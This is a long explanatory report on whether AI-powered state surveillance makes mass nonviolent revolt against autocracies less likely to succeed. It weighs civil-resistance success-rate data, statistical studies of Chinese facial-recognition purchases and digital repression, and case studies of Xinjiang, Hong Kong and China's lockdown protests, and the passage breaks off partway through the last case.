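# Will AI surveillance make mass nonviolent revolt against autocracies far less likely to succeed?

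## The falling success rate of nonviolent revolt and the explanations for it

In a nonviolent revolt, also called civil resistance, unarmed people try to force political change through protests, strikes and refusals to cooperate. Such movements helped end communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 and drove out Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019. Over the past fifty years, unarmed revolt has overtaken armed struggle as the most common way to try to overthrow a government, but since about 2010 it has failed more often than before. In the same period, autocratic governments have acquired facial recognition cameras and software that searches social media for dissent, and some writers expect these tools to make successful revolts much rarer still. Scholars disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline so far, and the answer affects how much further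 we should expect the success rate to fall.

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning to identify, track or rate people using data from cameras, phones and records. It is one form of digital repression by states, which also includes censorship, internet shutdowns and online propaganda. Much digital repression doesn't need AI, so evidence that the internet has made nonviolent revolts less likely to succeed is not necessarily evidence that AI has.

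### How unarmed revolts win

A dictator depends on soldiers to shoot, officials to process paperwork, and business owners to keep paying and producing. Scholars call it defection when such people refuse to keep serving the regime. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who runs the largest dataset on these revolts, argues in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that big movements win mainly because size produces defections. A large and varied crowd disrupts more of daily life and has personal ties to more of the people the regime relies on. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Chenoweth recounts in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that police outside the presidential palace in Belgrade in 2000 ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and that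 some of them later explained they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it.

Police could film crowds long before AI, but someone had to watch the film and recognize the faces. Facial recognition software converts each face into a string of numbers and searches a database of identity photographs for near matches, so police can get names from the footage. Phone records show which handsets were near a square on a given evening, and machine learning can pick out people who keep turning up or who link groups that otherwise have no contact. Censors can use similar software to flag posts in volumes too large for people to read. The state often had this data already, but AI reduces the labor needed to use it.

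### Where surveillance could break the process

*Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), a United States Institute of Peace report by Matthew Cebul and Jonathan Pinckney, describes two ways this could hurt a movement. The report calls the first legibility, meaning how easily the state can see and interpret what people are doing. Revolts have usually started in places the state couldn't see into very well, such as the East German churches that sheltered peace protests in the 1980s, or the market associations that helped organize the Iranian revolution. Once people plan online, the state can map who knows whom and lock up the organizers before a crowd exists. Sometimes it doesn't need to arrest anyone. When officials in the Chinese city of Chengdu noticed online plans for a Saturday demonstration, they extended the working week through the weekend.

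In Cebul and Pinckney's other mechanism, surveillance makes defection less likely. Soldiers and police tend to break with a regime when it gives them orders they find excessive, as in Tunisia, where military leaders refused to suppress the uprising of 2010–11 and President Ben Ali fled. A regime that catches movements early has less need to give such orders, so soldiers and police have fewer occasions to refuse. Cebul and Pinckney add that software lets a small group of closely monitored specialists do work that once took large numbers of informants and officers, any of whom might have had relatives among the protesters.

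Arresting a few people early can have a disproportionately large effect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

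Suppose instead that the police arrest the person with threshold 1 the night before. The person with threshold 0 still goes out, but everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so they stay home. Only one person protests, though the other 99 hold the same views as before. An arrest further along the chain shrinks the protest less. If the police arrest only the person with threshold 60, 60 people still turn out. Fear can also prevent the protest without any arrests. If the cameras raise everyone's threshold by just one, nobody will go first, so nobody protests.

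The example is deliberately fragile. If a second person has threshold 1, the arrest no longer stops the protest from spreading. Real populations have many people at most thresholds, and an arrest can make the victim's friends angry enough to lower their own. So a surveillance system that misses a real opponent (a false negative) may achieve little by catching the others. How often that happens is an empirical question.

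Nobody, including the ruler, can know people's thresholds in advance. People who fear the state hide their political views, which makes the regime look more popular than it is. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Once a few people dissent openly, others discover that opposition is wider than they had thought, and support that looked solid can vanish in weeks. This is a large part of why revolts surprise the governments they bring down. It is unclear whether surveillance would help rulers learn what people think. Access to private messages might expose hidden views, but people who know the state is reading their messages will start to censor those too. Cebul and Pinckney expect even fairly crude monitoring to encourage self-censorship. A government could therefore track everyone's location and still understand their opinions less well than before.

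### What Chenoweth's count shows

Chenoweth's figures cover maximalist campaigns, which seek to remove the national leadership or win territorial independence. The dataset, NAVCO, includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak and as a result of its own actions. Under this strict rule, India's independence movement is only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave, Harvard Magazine notes.

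Chenoweth counts 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019, 325 of them overwhelmingly nonviolent. Of the campaigns that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. The success rate for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been under 34 percent, while the rate for violent campaigns has been 8 percent.

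Campaigns also became smaller and more likely to include violence. At their peak, campaigns drew an average of 2.7 percent of the national population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent since 2010. About 30 to 35 percent of nonviolent movements from the 1970s to 2010 had a violent flank, meaning a fringe that fought police or attacked opponents. That share rose to more than half in 2010–19.

Figures for later years are harder to find. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) reported that nonviolent campaigns were seeing their lowest success rates in more than a century. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) cites a rate of 21 percent for the years just after 1945, taken from Chenoweth's earlier article, so if both claims are right, the newest rate must be below 21 percent. The data behind the 2022 article run to 2021, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects*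 page gives no release date for them. Harvard Magazine was still using "below 34 percent" in mid-2025. The record since then is mixed, with several youth-led uprisings toppling governments, as *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) observes.

The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, reports a much higher failure rate. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The page gives no method or list of cases. This figure can't measure the same thing as the 34 percent success rate, which would leave at most two thirds of campaigns failing. The Lab is probably counting something narrower. NAVCO counts a movement that ousts its president as a success even if a general replaces him, but that movement has failed if its goal was democracy. Failures after 2019 may also have raised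 the Lab's figure. These explanations are guesses, though, and the 34 percent figure is safer to reason from.

The research that made the dataset famous is also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Crabtree and Holbein reanalyzed *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued that unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. Crabtree and Holbein found misreported results and estimates that shift with modest changes to the statistical models, and they conclude that the evidence gives no clear basis for a substantial nonviolent advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, then a working paper in August whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". This dispute is about how the success of unarmed campaigns compares with that of armed ones. The fall in success over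 time is a simple count that doesn't depend on those models, but it does depend on the same project's judgments about what counts as a campaign and which campaigns succeeded.

In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026), Breza Race Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib, who both work for organizations that promote nonviolent action, argue that judging a movement by whether the leader falls within a single cycle of protest hides real gains. Serbia's student movement illustrates their point. It began protesting after a deadly building collapse in late 2024 and won a parliamentary majority in November 2026, according to Review of Democracy's *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026). If the movement peaked with the huge Belgrade rally of March 2025, that victory came too late to count as a success under the one-year rule.

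This criticism is persuasive about the level of the success rate but weaker about its decline. Chenoweth has used much the same rule for every decade, so the rule can exaggerate the fall only if partial and delayed gains have become more common since 2010, which nobody seems to have shown. The rule can also overstate a movement's success. Egypt's 2011 uprising removed Hosni Mubarak within weeks, but military rule returned about two years later.

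### Smarter regimes or weaker movements

Chenoweth's explanation for the decline has changed over the years. In an interview with Michelle Nicholasen, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, which drew on data through 2017, Chenoweth emphasized "smart repression", meaning selective measures, such as arresting organizers early, that stop a movement without the public anger that open violence provokes. Chenoweth thought that regimes had overcome whatever advantage the internet once gave activists, and that social media had made it easy to see whose side anyone was on. Chenoweth gave the example of Sudan in 2011, where the security services allegedly created a Facebook event for an uprising. About 17,000 people said they would come, and security forces rounded up many of those who came, tortured some of them for their passwords, and used the accounts to find others.

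A 2017 article by Chenoweth had already listed fourteen methods by which regimes have adapted, with surveillance and infiltration sharing a single entry. Peace Science Digest's *Nonviolent Resistance and Government Repression* reproduces the list, which also includes paying off the inner circle, sending in plain-clothes provocateurs, overloading civil society groups with paperwork and blaming foreigners.

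By 2020 Chenoweth had come to think that changes in the movements best explained the falling success rate. Movements had visibly become smaller and more tolerant of violent fringes, and they relied on marches while neglecting general strikes, which do more damage to a regime. States may well have learned to anticipate revolt, but Chenoweth thought the claim that today's regimes are unusually entrenched was hindsight, since observers call a regime immovable until it falls and weak afterwards.

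Chenoweth also attributes part of the decline to movements' heavy reliance on social media, drawing on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Tufekci argues that movements used to learn how to work together while preparing for their first big protest, because filling a capital's streets took months before the internet. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, money, food and speakers, and to settle quarrels among themselves about what to demand. By the day of the march they had an organization that could make decisions and bargain, and politicians who saw the crowd knew roughly how capable that organization was. A movement that gathers through social media can produce a crowd of the same size in days without building such an organization, so the crowd is a much weaker sign of what the movement can do next. Nobody has the authority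 to accept when the government offers talks, or the ability to switch the movement to a strike when the police clear the square.

This explanation gives digital technology a large role in the decline, but AI and even the state only a small one. It is probably the strongest rival to the surveillance explanation. But the two are harder to tell apart than Chenoweth's division between regimes and movements suggests, because bad organizing and successful intimidation would both produce smaller, looser movements. Participation could have halved because organizers got worse at recruiting, or because people were afraid of being identified. Movements may avoid having leaders for ideological reasons, or because the police arrest leaders. Chenoweth concedes part of this by noting that easier communication also means easier surveillance.

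In 2025 the emphasis shifted back towards the state, when Chenoweth, speaking to Harvard Magazine, singled out a fall in defections, especially among security forces. Cebul and Pinckney would expect AI surveillance to have this effect. But Chenoweth attributes the fall to regimes training troops not to sympathise with protesters, purging officers whose loyalty they doubt, and borrowing forces from friendly autocrats, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain.

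The record of crackdowns doesn't fit the AI mechanism well either, at least for the earlier years. According to the Peace Science Digest summary, 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent from 1900 to 2006. That share should have fallen if better monitoring were reducing regimes' need to shoot. Mass killings did become rarer in the last years of those data, so regimes may have been learning some restraint.

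### Timing, armed revolts and the number of attempts

Facial recognition came too late to have caused the decline. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), date the fall in the success rate from 2001. Software that matched faces about as well as people do arrived around 2014, and police forces then needed years to buy and install it. Holmberg, a graduate student at Uppsala, compared campaigns of 1945–1999 with those of 2000–2013 and found that the later ones already mobilized fewer people and had less leverage over their opponents. The study is modest, but its data stop before AI surveillance could have mattered much. In the interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth put the success rate for the preceding eight years at 33 percent. The figure stayed about the same with two more years of data, a period when facial recognition was spreading quickly.

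Older digital repression passes this test more easily. Sudan's fake Facebook event needed convincing graphic design and police willing to torture people, but it didn't need machine learning. AI could still have contributed to the further drop that Chenoweth reported in 2022. But that drop coincided with the pandemic, which gave governments everywhere a new excuse to ban gatherings, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

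Armed revolts have also been succeeding less often since the 1970s, which complicates most explanations for the nonviolent decline. The armed decline began far too early for AI to have caused it, and reliance on marches and Facebook can't explain why guerrillas lose. A common cause would have to be something like stronger or better-connected regimes. But the loss of foreign funding accounts for much of the armed decline. The United States and the Soviet Union financed dozens of armed groups during the Cold War, and most of that money stopped after 1991. The parallel therefore counts against AI as the main cause of both declines, but doesn't establish that they share a cause.

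Then there is the possibility that the fall is partly an effect of more people trying. Chenoweth counts 96 nonviolent campaigns that began in 2010–19, against 60 in the decade before, itself a record at the time. To put a hypothetical number to it, suppose that half of the earlier 60 succeeded, which makes 30 wins. A third of 96 is 32 wins. On those figures revolts succeeded as often as ever in absolute terms, and the rate fell because 36 extra campaigns, many of them perhaps small and hasty, added almost nothing to the total. The drop in average participation would fit that story as well. (The sum is rough, because some campaigns were still running when the decade ended.)

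Chenoweth rejected this explanation because armed campaigns have also become fewer, yet they too succeed less often. That reply isn't conclusive, since armed groups lost their sponsors, which could account for their decline. A better test would compare campaigns of similar size against similar regimes in the two decades, which the published rates don't do. Until someone makes that comparison, selection could explain a good part of the fall since the 2000s, and AI could explain only the rest.

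The rise from 60 campaigns to 96 is also evidence against the idea that surveillance was stopping revolts before they began, at least worldwide. It may still have done so in particular countries, but NAVCO could miss those cases because it counts only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. A movement that police break up at 200 members is not counted, even as a failure. If AI surveillance works best at that early stage, the campaign success rate leaves out the cases where it is most effective. Finding those cases requires data on local unrest and police purchases, like the data used in *AI-tocracy*, a study of Chinese cities.

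## Statistical studies of surveillance and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether Chinese police who buy facial recognition software later face less unrest. The economists combined a list of 9,267 incidents of unrest in 2014–2020 with a database of nearly 3 million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed in 2013–2019. The incidents came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. By matching the contracts with a list of 7,837 facial recognition firms, the economists found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one 2018 purchase, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

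Only about a quarter of the incidents counted as unrest were protests. The rest were milder events: demands for things such as aid or a change of policy, and threats of actions such as a boycott.

### The weather test

The economists first looked at what police did after unrest, comparing each prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures normally vary), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

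Comparing unrest in places with more and less facial recognition can be misleading, because police buy the software where there has been unrest, and unrest in one quarter tends to carry over into the next. Places with a lot of facial recognition could therefore have a lot of unrest even if the software reduced it, just as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't.

The economists needed something that affects unrest but that police can't control, and they chose the weather. Weather can keep people off the streets, get in the way of the police, or cause hardship that people then protest about. A statistical procedure sorted through 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, and picked the combinations that best predicted unrest. The economists then asked whether weather that favors unrest produces less of it where police already have the software.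 In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = a × software + b × weather + c × (weather × software) + fixed effects

"Software" is the stock of police purchases up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The fixed effects control for permanent differences between places and for shocks that affect the whole country. If the software suppresses unrest, c should be negative, because favorable weather would then increase unrest less where police have more software.

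The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. So in a place with an average stock of software, weather one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a place whose stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost nothing to about a half.

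Further checks suggest that the AI itself reduced unrest. High-resolution cameras alone did not, but where police had bought both cameras and software, the effect of favorable weather on unrest fell by more than half. The economists also repeated the test with facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools. Those purchases made no detectable difference, which counts against the possibility that modern, well-run local governments both buy more of the technology and have calmer populations. Few other studies come as close to separating the effect of AI from that of older tools of repression.

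### From local unrest to revolt

Beraja and colleagues write that they can't directly estimate the effect of the purchases on later unrest, so they measure how far the purchases weaken the effect of the weather. Their result therefore doesn't mean that the software reduced unrest by a quarter. In a three-month period with average weather, extra software makes a difference of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation in their equation. Police buy software for restless places, so that figure may well understate the effect, and we don't know how much unrest the software prevented overall.

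Weather alone was a poor predictor of local unrest, and worked well only when combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The test may therefore measure how readily people in one city join in when people in other cities are already protesting. That would make it more relevant to revolts, which usually have to spread between cities, but this mechanism is a guess.

Police also didn't buy software at random. A department that bought it may have recruited informants or started visiting known troublemakers at the same time, and the comparison with banks and schools can't rule that out. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring, but hiring figures wouldn't show a change in what existing officers do.

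Another concern is that censorship could remove incidents from the news reports that GDELT relies on. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others. This reply is reasonable, but it would fail if police who buy the software also get better at keeping all kinds of incidents out of the news.

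The biggest limitation of this evidence is that it concerns local unrest rather than campaigns to remove a government. Most people who demand unpaid wages aren't trying to bring down the Communist Party. Facial recognition might work better against a revolt than against a wage protest, because police could detain the organizers early. It might also be less effective, because people angry enough to join a revolt may no longer care whether a camera sees them. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce, not that China's political stability rests mainly on it.

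### Why protest in China could rise anyway

Protest in China seems to have increased since the period they studied. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. Freedom House, an American organization that tracks political rights, collects these cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and uses a machine learning algorithm to help find them.

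Recorded protests have since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) counted 846 events between April and June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, bringing the total since June 2022 to 15,820. But Freedom House thinks censorship caused much of the fall. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that protest-related posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. Recorded protests can evidently fall sharply without a similar fall in actual protests. The rise in 2025 is also somewhat uncertain, because the count depends on how many posts survive long enough for researchers to find them.

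Even if the rise was real, it wouldn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, which compares places with more and less software and doesn't try to explain the national trend. Suppose a city would have 100 protests a year without surveillance, and an economic slump doubles this to 200. If surveillance prevents a quarter of them, the city has 150 protests, a rise of half even though the surveillance is working. China has had a slump of this kind in its property sector, and homeowners led 36 percent of the protests in the latest count, many of them over management fees. The two datasets also cover different years, since one ends in 2020 and the other begins in 2022.

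The type of protest matters. Facial recognition deters people who are afraid of being identified, but homeowners who gather outside a Party office to complain about their building's managers often want officials to know who they are. Arrests can also draw more people into a protest. In Chongqing in June 2026, residents protested outside the home of a man accused of torturing cats and dogs. When police detained some of them on the first day, more people came out. Police broke up the protest after four days.

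The Monitor's counts are good evidence that AI surveillance hasn't ended protest in China, but they don't show how many protests there would have been without it.

### Digital repression in other dictatorships

Cross-country studies have had to use broader measures than police purchases. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 and scored digital repression using experts' ratings of six government practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and setting up state-controlled alternatives to social media. None of the six requires AI. Eritrea and Tajikistan scored higher than their technical capacity would suggest, because a government needs little skill to turn off the internet.

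When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of an antigovernment protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest effect given the baseline of 58 percent. Frantz and colleagues' measure of the number of protests fell by roughly 6 to 10 percent. However, torture and political killings rose along with digital repression, which fits poorly with the theory that better monitoring lets rulers do without violence. Frantz and colleagues suggest that digital tools help regimes identify whom to attack, and cite research on Syria by Anita Gohdes, who found that the government's violence was more targeted where it could monitor the internet.

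The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weaker. In a typical year about 3.7 percent of the dictatorships collapsed. A regime that scored one point higher than another was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse, but this result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed. The sample included only 41 collapses, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

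Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright made a stronger claim for a general audience in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, the text of their 2020 Foreign Affairs essay "The Digital Dictators". They argued that digital autocracies had become far more durable than their predecessors, noting that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. But much else changed around 2000, and their own tests don't show that digital repression caused the difference.

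Even the finding on protest leaves the cause uncertain. The essay's main example is Cambodia, which had 36 antigovernment protests in 2014 and one in 2017. In between, the government set up a unit to monitor the internet and gave itself broad control over telecoms companies. It had also used brute force against the protesters, and the protest counts don't distinguish the effect of force from that of monitoring. Comparing each dictatorship with itself over time removes permanent differences between countries, but a government that increases its control online is probably increasing it elsewhere too. The experts' ratings may add to the problem, because an expert who knows that a country has had few protests may assume that its censors are effective.

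### Counting countries that have the technology

The political scientist Steven Feldstein has tried to track AI surveillance itself. Feldstein's first index, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2019, covered 176 countries and found AI surveillance in 75 of them. The latest total is 97 out of 179, according to Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. He looks for public evidence of four kinds of system:

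| System | Countries, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as software that predicts crime | 69 |
| Smart or safe cities, which pool data from thousands of sensors | 64 |
| Automated monitoring of social media | 38 |

The index records whether a government has a system, not whether the system works or how officials use it. A city that uses facial recognition to find missing children counts the same as one that uses it to find dissidents. Feldstein (2022) notes in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* that 52 of the 97 countries are democracies. Part of the increase since 2019 may also reflect better records. If revolts fail more often in countries on the list, that alone would be very weak evidence about the effect of AI.

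Feldstein (2021), in *The Rise of Digital Repression*, drew on fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia and found that governments' digital strategies depend on factors such as political leadership and how repressive the government already is. Rulers who were going to crack down anyway are therefore more likely to have surveillance technology, which will make it look more effective than it is.

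### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems

Chinese police purchases also have effects abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that firms that won a police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms made 215.

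Established democracies bought more surveillance AI, about 18 deals per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought a lot relative to their imports of other advanced technology. They were especially likely to buy from China, and more likely to do so in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and their imports of other advanced technology did not jump in the same way.

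None of this shows whether protest falls after the equipment arrives. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, the economists noted that democratic institutions tend to weaken when these governments import surveillance AI, but they attributed both the imports and the weakening to a regime's pursuit of control and did not claim that the AI caused the decline. They also found suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that import a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest are less likely to become mature democracies. Such governments often import military technology at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributes.

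Researchers also disagree about whether Chinese supply or local demand drives the trade. The best evidence for supply is that Chinese exports of surveillance AI go disproportionately to autocracies, while American exports don't. If only demand mattered, we might expect autocrats to favor American systems as well. But the jump in imports during unrest suggests that demand matters, since Chinese exporters don't cause the protests. Autocrats also have other suppliers. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues mention American facial recognition in Saudi Arabia and Israeli and Italian surveillance software in Uganda.

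Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), emphasize governments' demand for surveillance systems. They observe that Myanmar's junta wants these systems, but so do elected governments in Indonesia and the Philippines, and they think the buyers share a wish for control rather than an ideology. This explanation is compatible with the one based on supply. Unrest may determine when a government buys, while Chinese firms determine what it can get and at what price.

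Ready-made surveillance systems probably matter most to governments that couldn't build their own, and Carrozza and colleagues think AI does the most harm in those countries. China spent decades building up neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations before it added AI, and people there still protest, as they did against COVID lockdowns in 2022. An established autocracy like China may gain relatively little from better software. A government only starting to become autocratic has no such network, and ready-made systems let it quickly set up monitoring that would once have taken decades to develop.

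This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result, and China's experience also supports the opposite conclusion. If Chinese surveillance depends on committees and local officials, a government that buys the cameras but lacks such people may get much less for its money. Someone still has to check the matches, find the person and knock on the door. Chinese police departments changed whom they hired after buying facial recognition, and a new autocrat with a small or disloyal police force may struggle to do the same.

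## What happened when mass protest met AI surveillance

In individual cases, we can look at what police did with the technology, what else the state did, and which of these decided the outcome. Most of the best-documented cases drew attention because the surveillance was extreme or the protests were huge, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI surveillance works. But we can use them to check whether it caused the outcomes people credit it with.

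### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the platform and had a security company reverse engineer it. According to the resulting Human Rights Watch report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the platform links each person's identity number to records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, gas stations and electricity meters, and to officials' notes from home visits.

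The platform sends an official to investigate when it detects something irregular, such as a person using a phone registered to someone else, consuming more electricity than normal, or leaving their home district without permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Relatives of people who have gone abroad can also be investigated. The official asks questions, picks an explanation from a menu (for high electricity use, one option is "renovation"), and notes whether the police should investigate further.

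The platform also restricts people who are not in custody. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after police released him from a detention center. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers advised him to avoid public places. Under Mao, the police could detain anyone found outside their registered district. The platform lets the state confine selected people in much the same way while other workers travel to wherever there is work.

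In 2019 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published leaked Chinese police bulletins about what happened to people on the platform's lists. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two thirds of the list. They couldn't find some of the others, and some had died but someone else kept using their identity cards. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but specialists who examined them for ICIJ judged them authentic.

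These figures show how much officials relied on the platform, but they aren't evidence that it was good at finding opponents. Police in some southern villages reportedly had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults. A government willing to detain people on that scale has little need to know which of them might organize a revolt, so this was close to the opposite of smart repression.

It is also unclear how much of the platform was AI. ICIJ describes it as an AI system, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver isn't the registered owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, so the central system may have been more sophisticated.

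The platform also relied heavily on human labor. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, cites a Chinese minister's figure of 7,629 "convenience police stations" in the region. In December 2017 the authorities sent more than a million officials to live in people's homes for a week, mostly in the countryside. One person told OHCHR that checkpoints had lengthened a journey from two and a half hours to nine. By credible estimates, the camps held up to a million people. All this happened at about the same time as the police began using the platform, so no comparison over time can isolate the software's effect.

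The decision to intern people on this scale was political. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, Greitens, Lee and Yazici date the change of strategy to early 2017 and think the Party's growing worry about Uyghur links to militants abroad likely triggered it. The platform probably made the roundup faster and escape harder. But a state that locks up as many as one in thirteen members of a population, and lodges officials with many of the rest, could probably prevent an uprising without the platform.

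Cebul and Pinckney expected software to protect regimes from defection by replacing informants and officers. In Xinjiang the state used more people than ever, but the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. This offers some support for the idea that software protects regimes from defection, and monitoring the police with it may matter as much to a ruler as monitoring the public.

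The repression continues, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) calls it "decade-long". In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used government purchasing records to show that police in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, as well as Xinjiang, were buying AI tools that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

### Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, a mass movement began before the police had made much visible use of AI. On June 9, 2019, more than a million people marched against a bill that would have let the city send criminal suspects to mainland China. The government eventually dropped the bill, but by then the protesters were also demanding democratic elections and an inquiry into police conduct, and some demonstrations had turned violent.

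Hong Kong's police could use software that matched faces in video footage to their databases, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Hong Kong police already have AI tech that can recognise faces* (2019). Bloomberg couldn't establish whether they were using it against the protesters. In June, a Hong Kong official had said that no department had acquired automated facial recognition for its security cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police facial recognition contract with iOmniscient reported by Bloomberg*.

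Protesters tried to avoid being identified. They wore masks, hid behind umbrellas, smashed cameras and pulled down "smart" lampposts, The Japan Times (2019) reported. They also shone laser pointers at police cameras, though a former police officer told BuzzFeed News (*Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops*) that the lasers were more likely to spoil the picture than to damage the camera. In October the government used an emergency law to ban masks, which suggests that masks did make people harder to identify, whether by software or by eye. Fear of identification changed how people protested, but for months it didn't keep them at home.

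The authorities then arrested more than 10,000 people, prosecuted 2,910 and convicted 1,475, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2024). Hong Kong Free Press' *How Hong Kong convicted 200 people for rioting during the 2019 protests* (2023) reported that prosecutors charged 765 people with rioting, which carries up to ten years in prison. Five years after the first arrests, 72 percent of those arrested still didn't know whether they would be charged, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *5 years after first 2019 protest arrests, fate of over 7,300 arrestees*. That uncertainty may discourage people from protesting again.

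After the pandemic reached Hong Kong in early 2020, the government restricted public gatherings. At the end of June, Beijing imposed a national security law with penalties of up to life imprisonment. In cases brought under this and related laws up to June 2025, courts refused bail 89 percent of the time, and defendants spent an average of 11 months in detention before trial, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hong Kong (China) 2025*. Reuters' *Awaiting Justice* reports 386 national security cases, far fewer than the 10,000 protest arrests, but they involved prominent politicians and journalists. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, mentions a man sentenced to 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan.

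The pandemic explains why the crowds disappeared in early 2020, but the arrests and the security law explain much better why they stayed away after the restrictions ended. Neither depended on AI. The police didn't need facial recognition to find opposition candidates who had campaigned in public, or editors whose names were in the newspaper. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* observes that the movement's lack of formal leaders didn't protect it, since many of its key organizers suffered repression.

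Secret use of facial recognition may have contributed to some of the arrests, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive. A future movement in Hong Kong would face much more facial recognition. Officials are testing drones to catch people smoking on construction sites and are reportedly considering adding facial recognition to them.

### China's lockdown protests

During the pandemic, China assigned residents green, yellow or red health codes, which appeared on their phones. A red code could bar someone from traveling, entering public places or even leaving home. In 2022, customers who couldn't withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to travel there to protest, but found that their codes had turned red. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), local officials had reportedly changed the codes to keep the depositors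 away.

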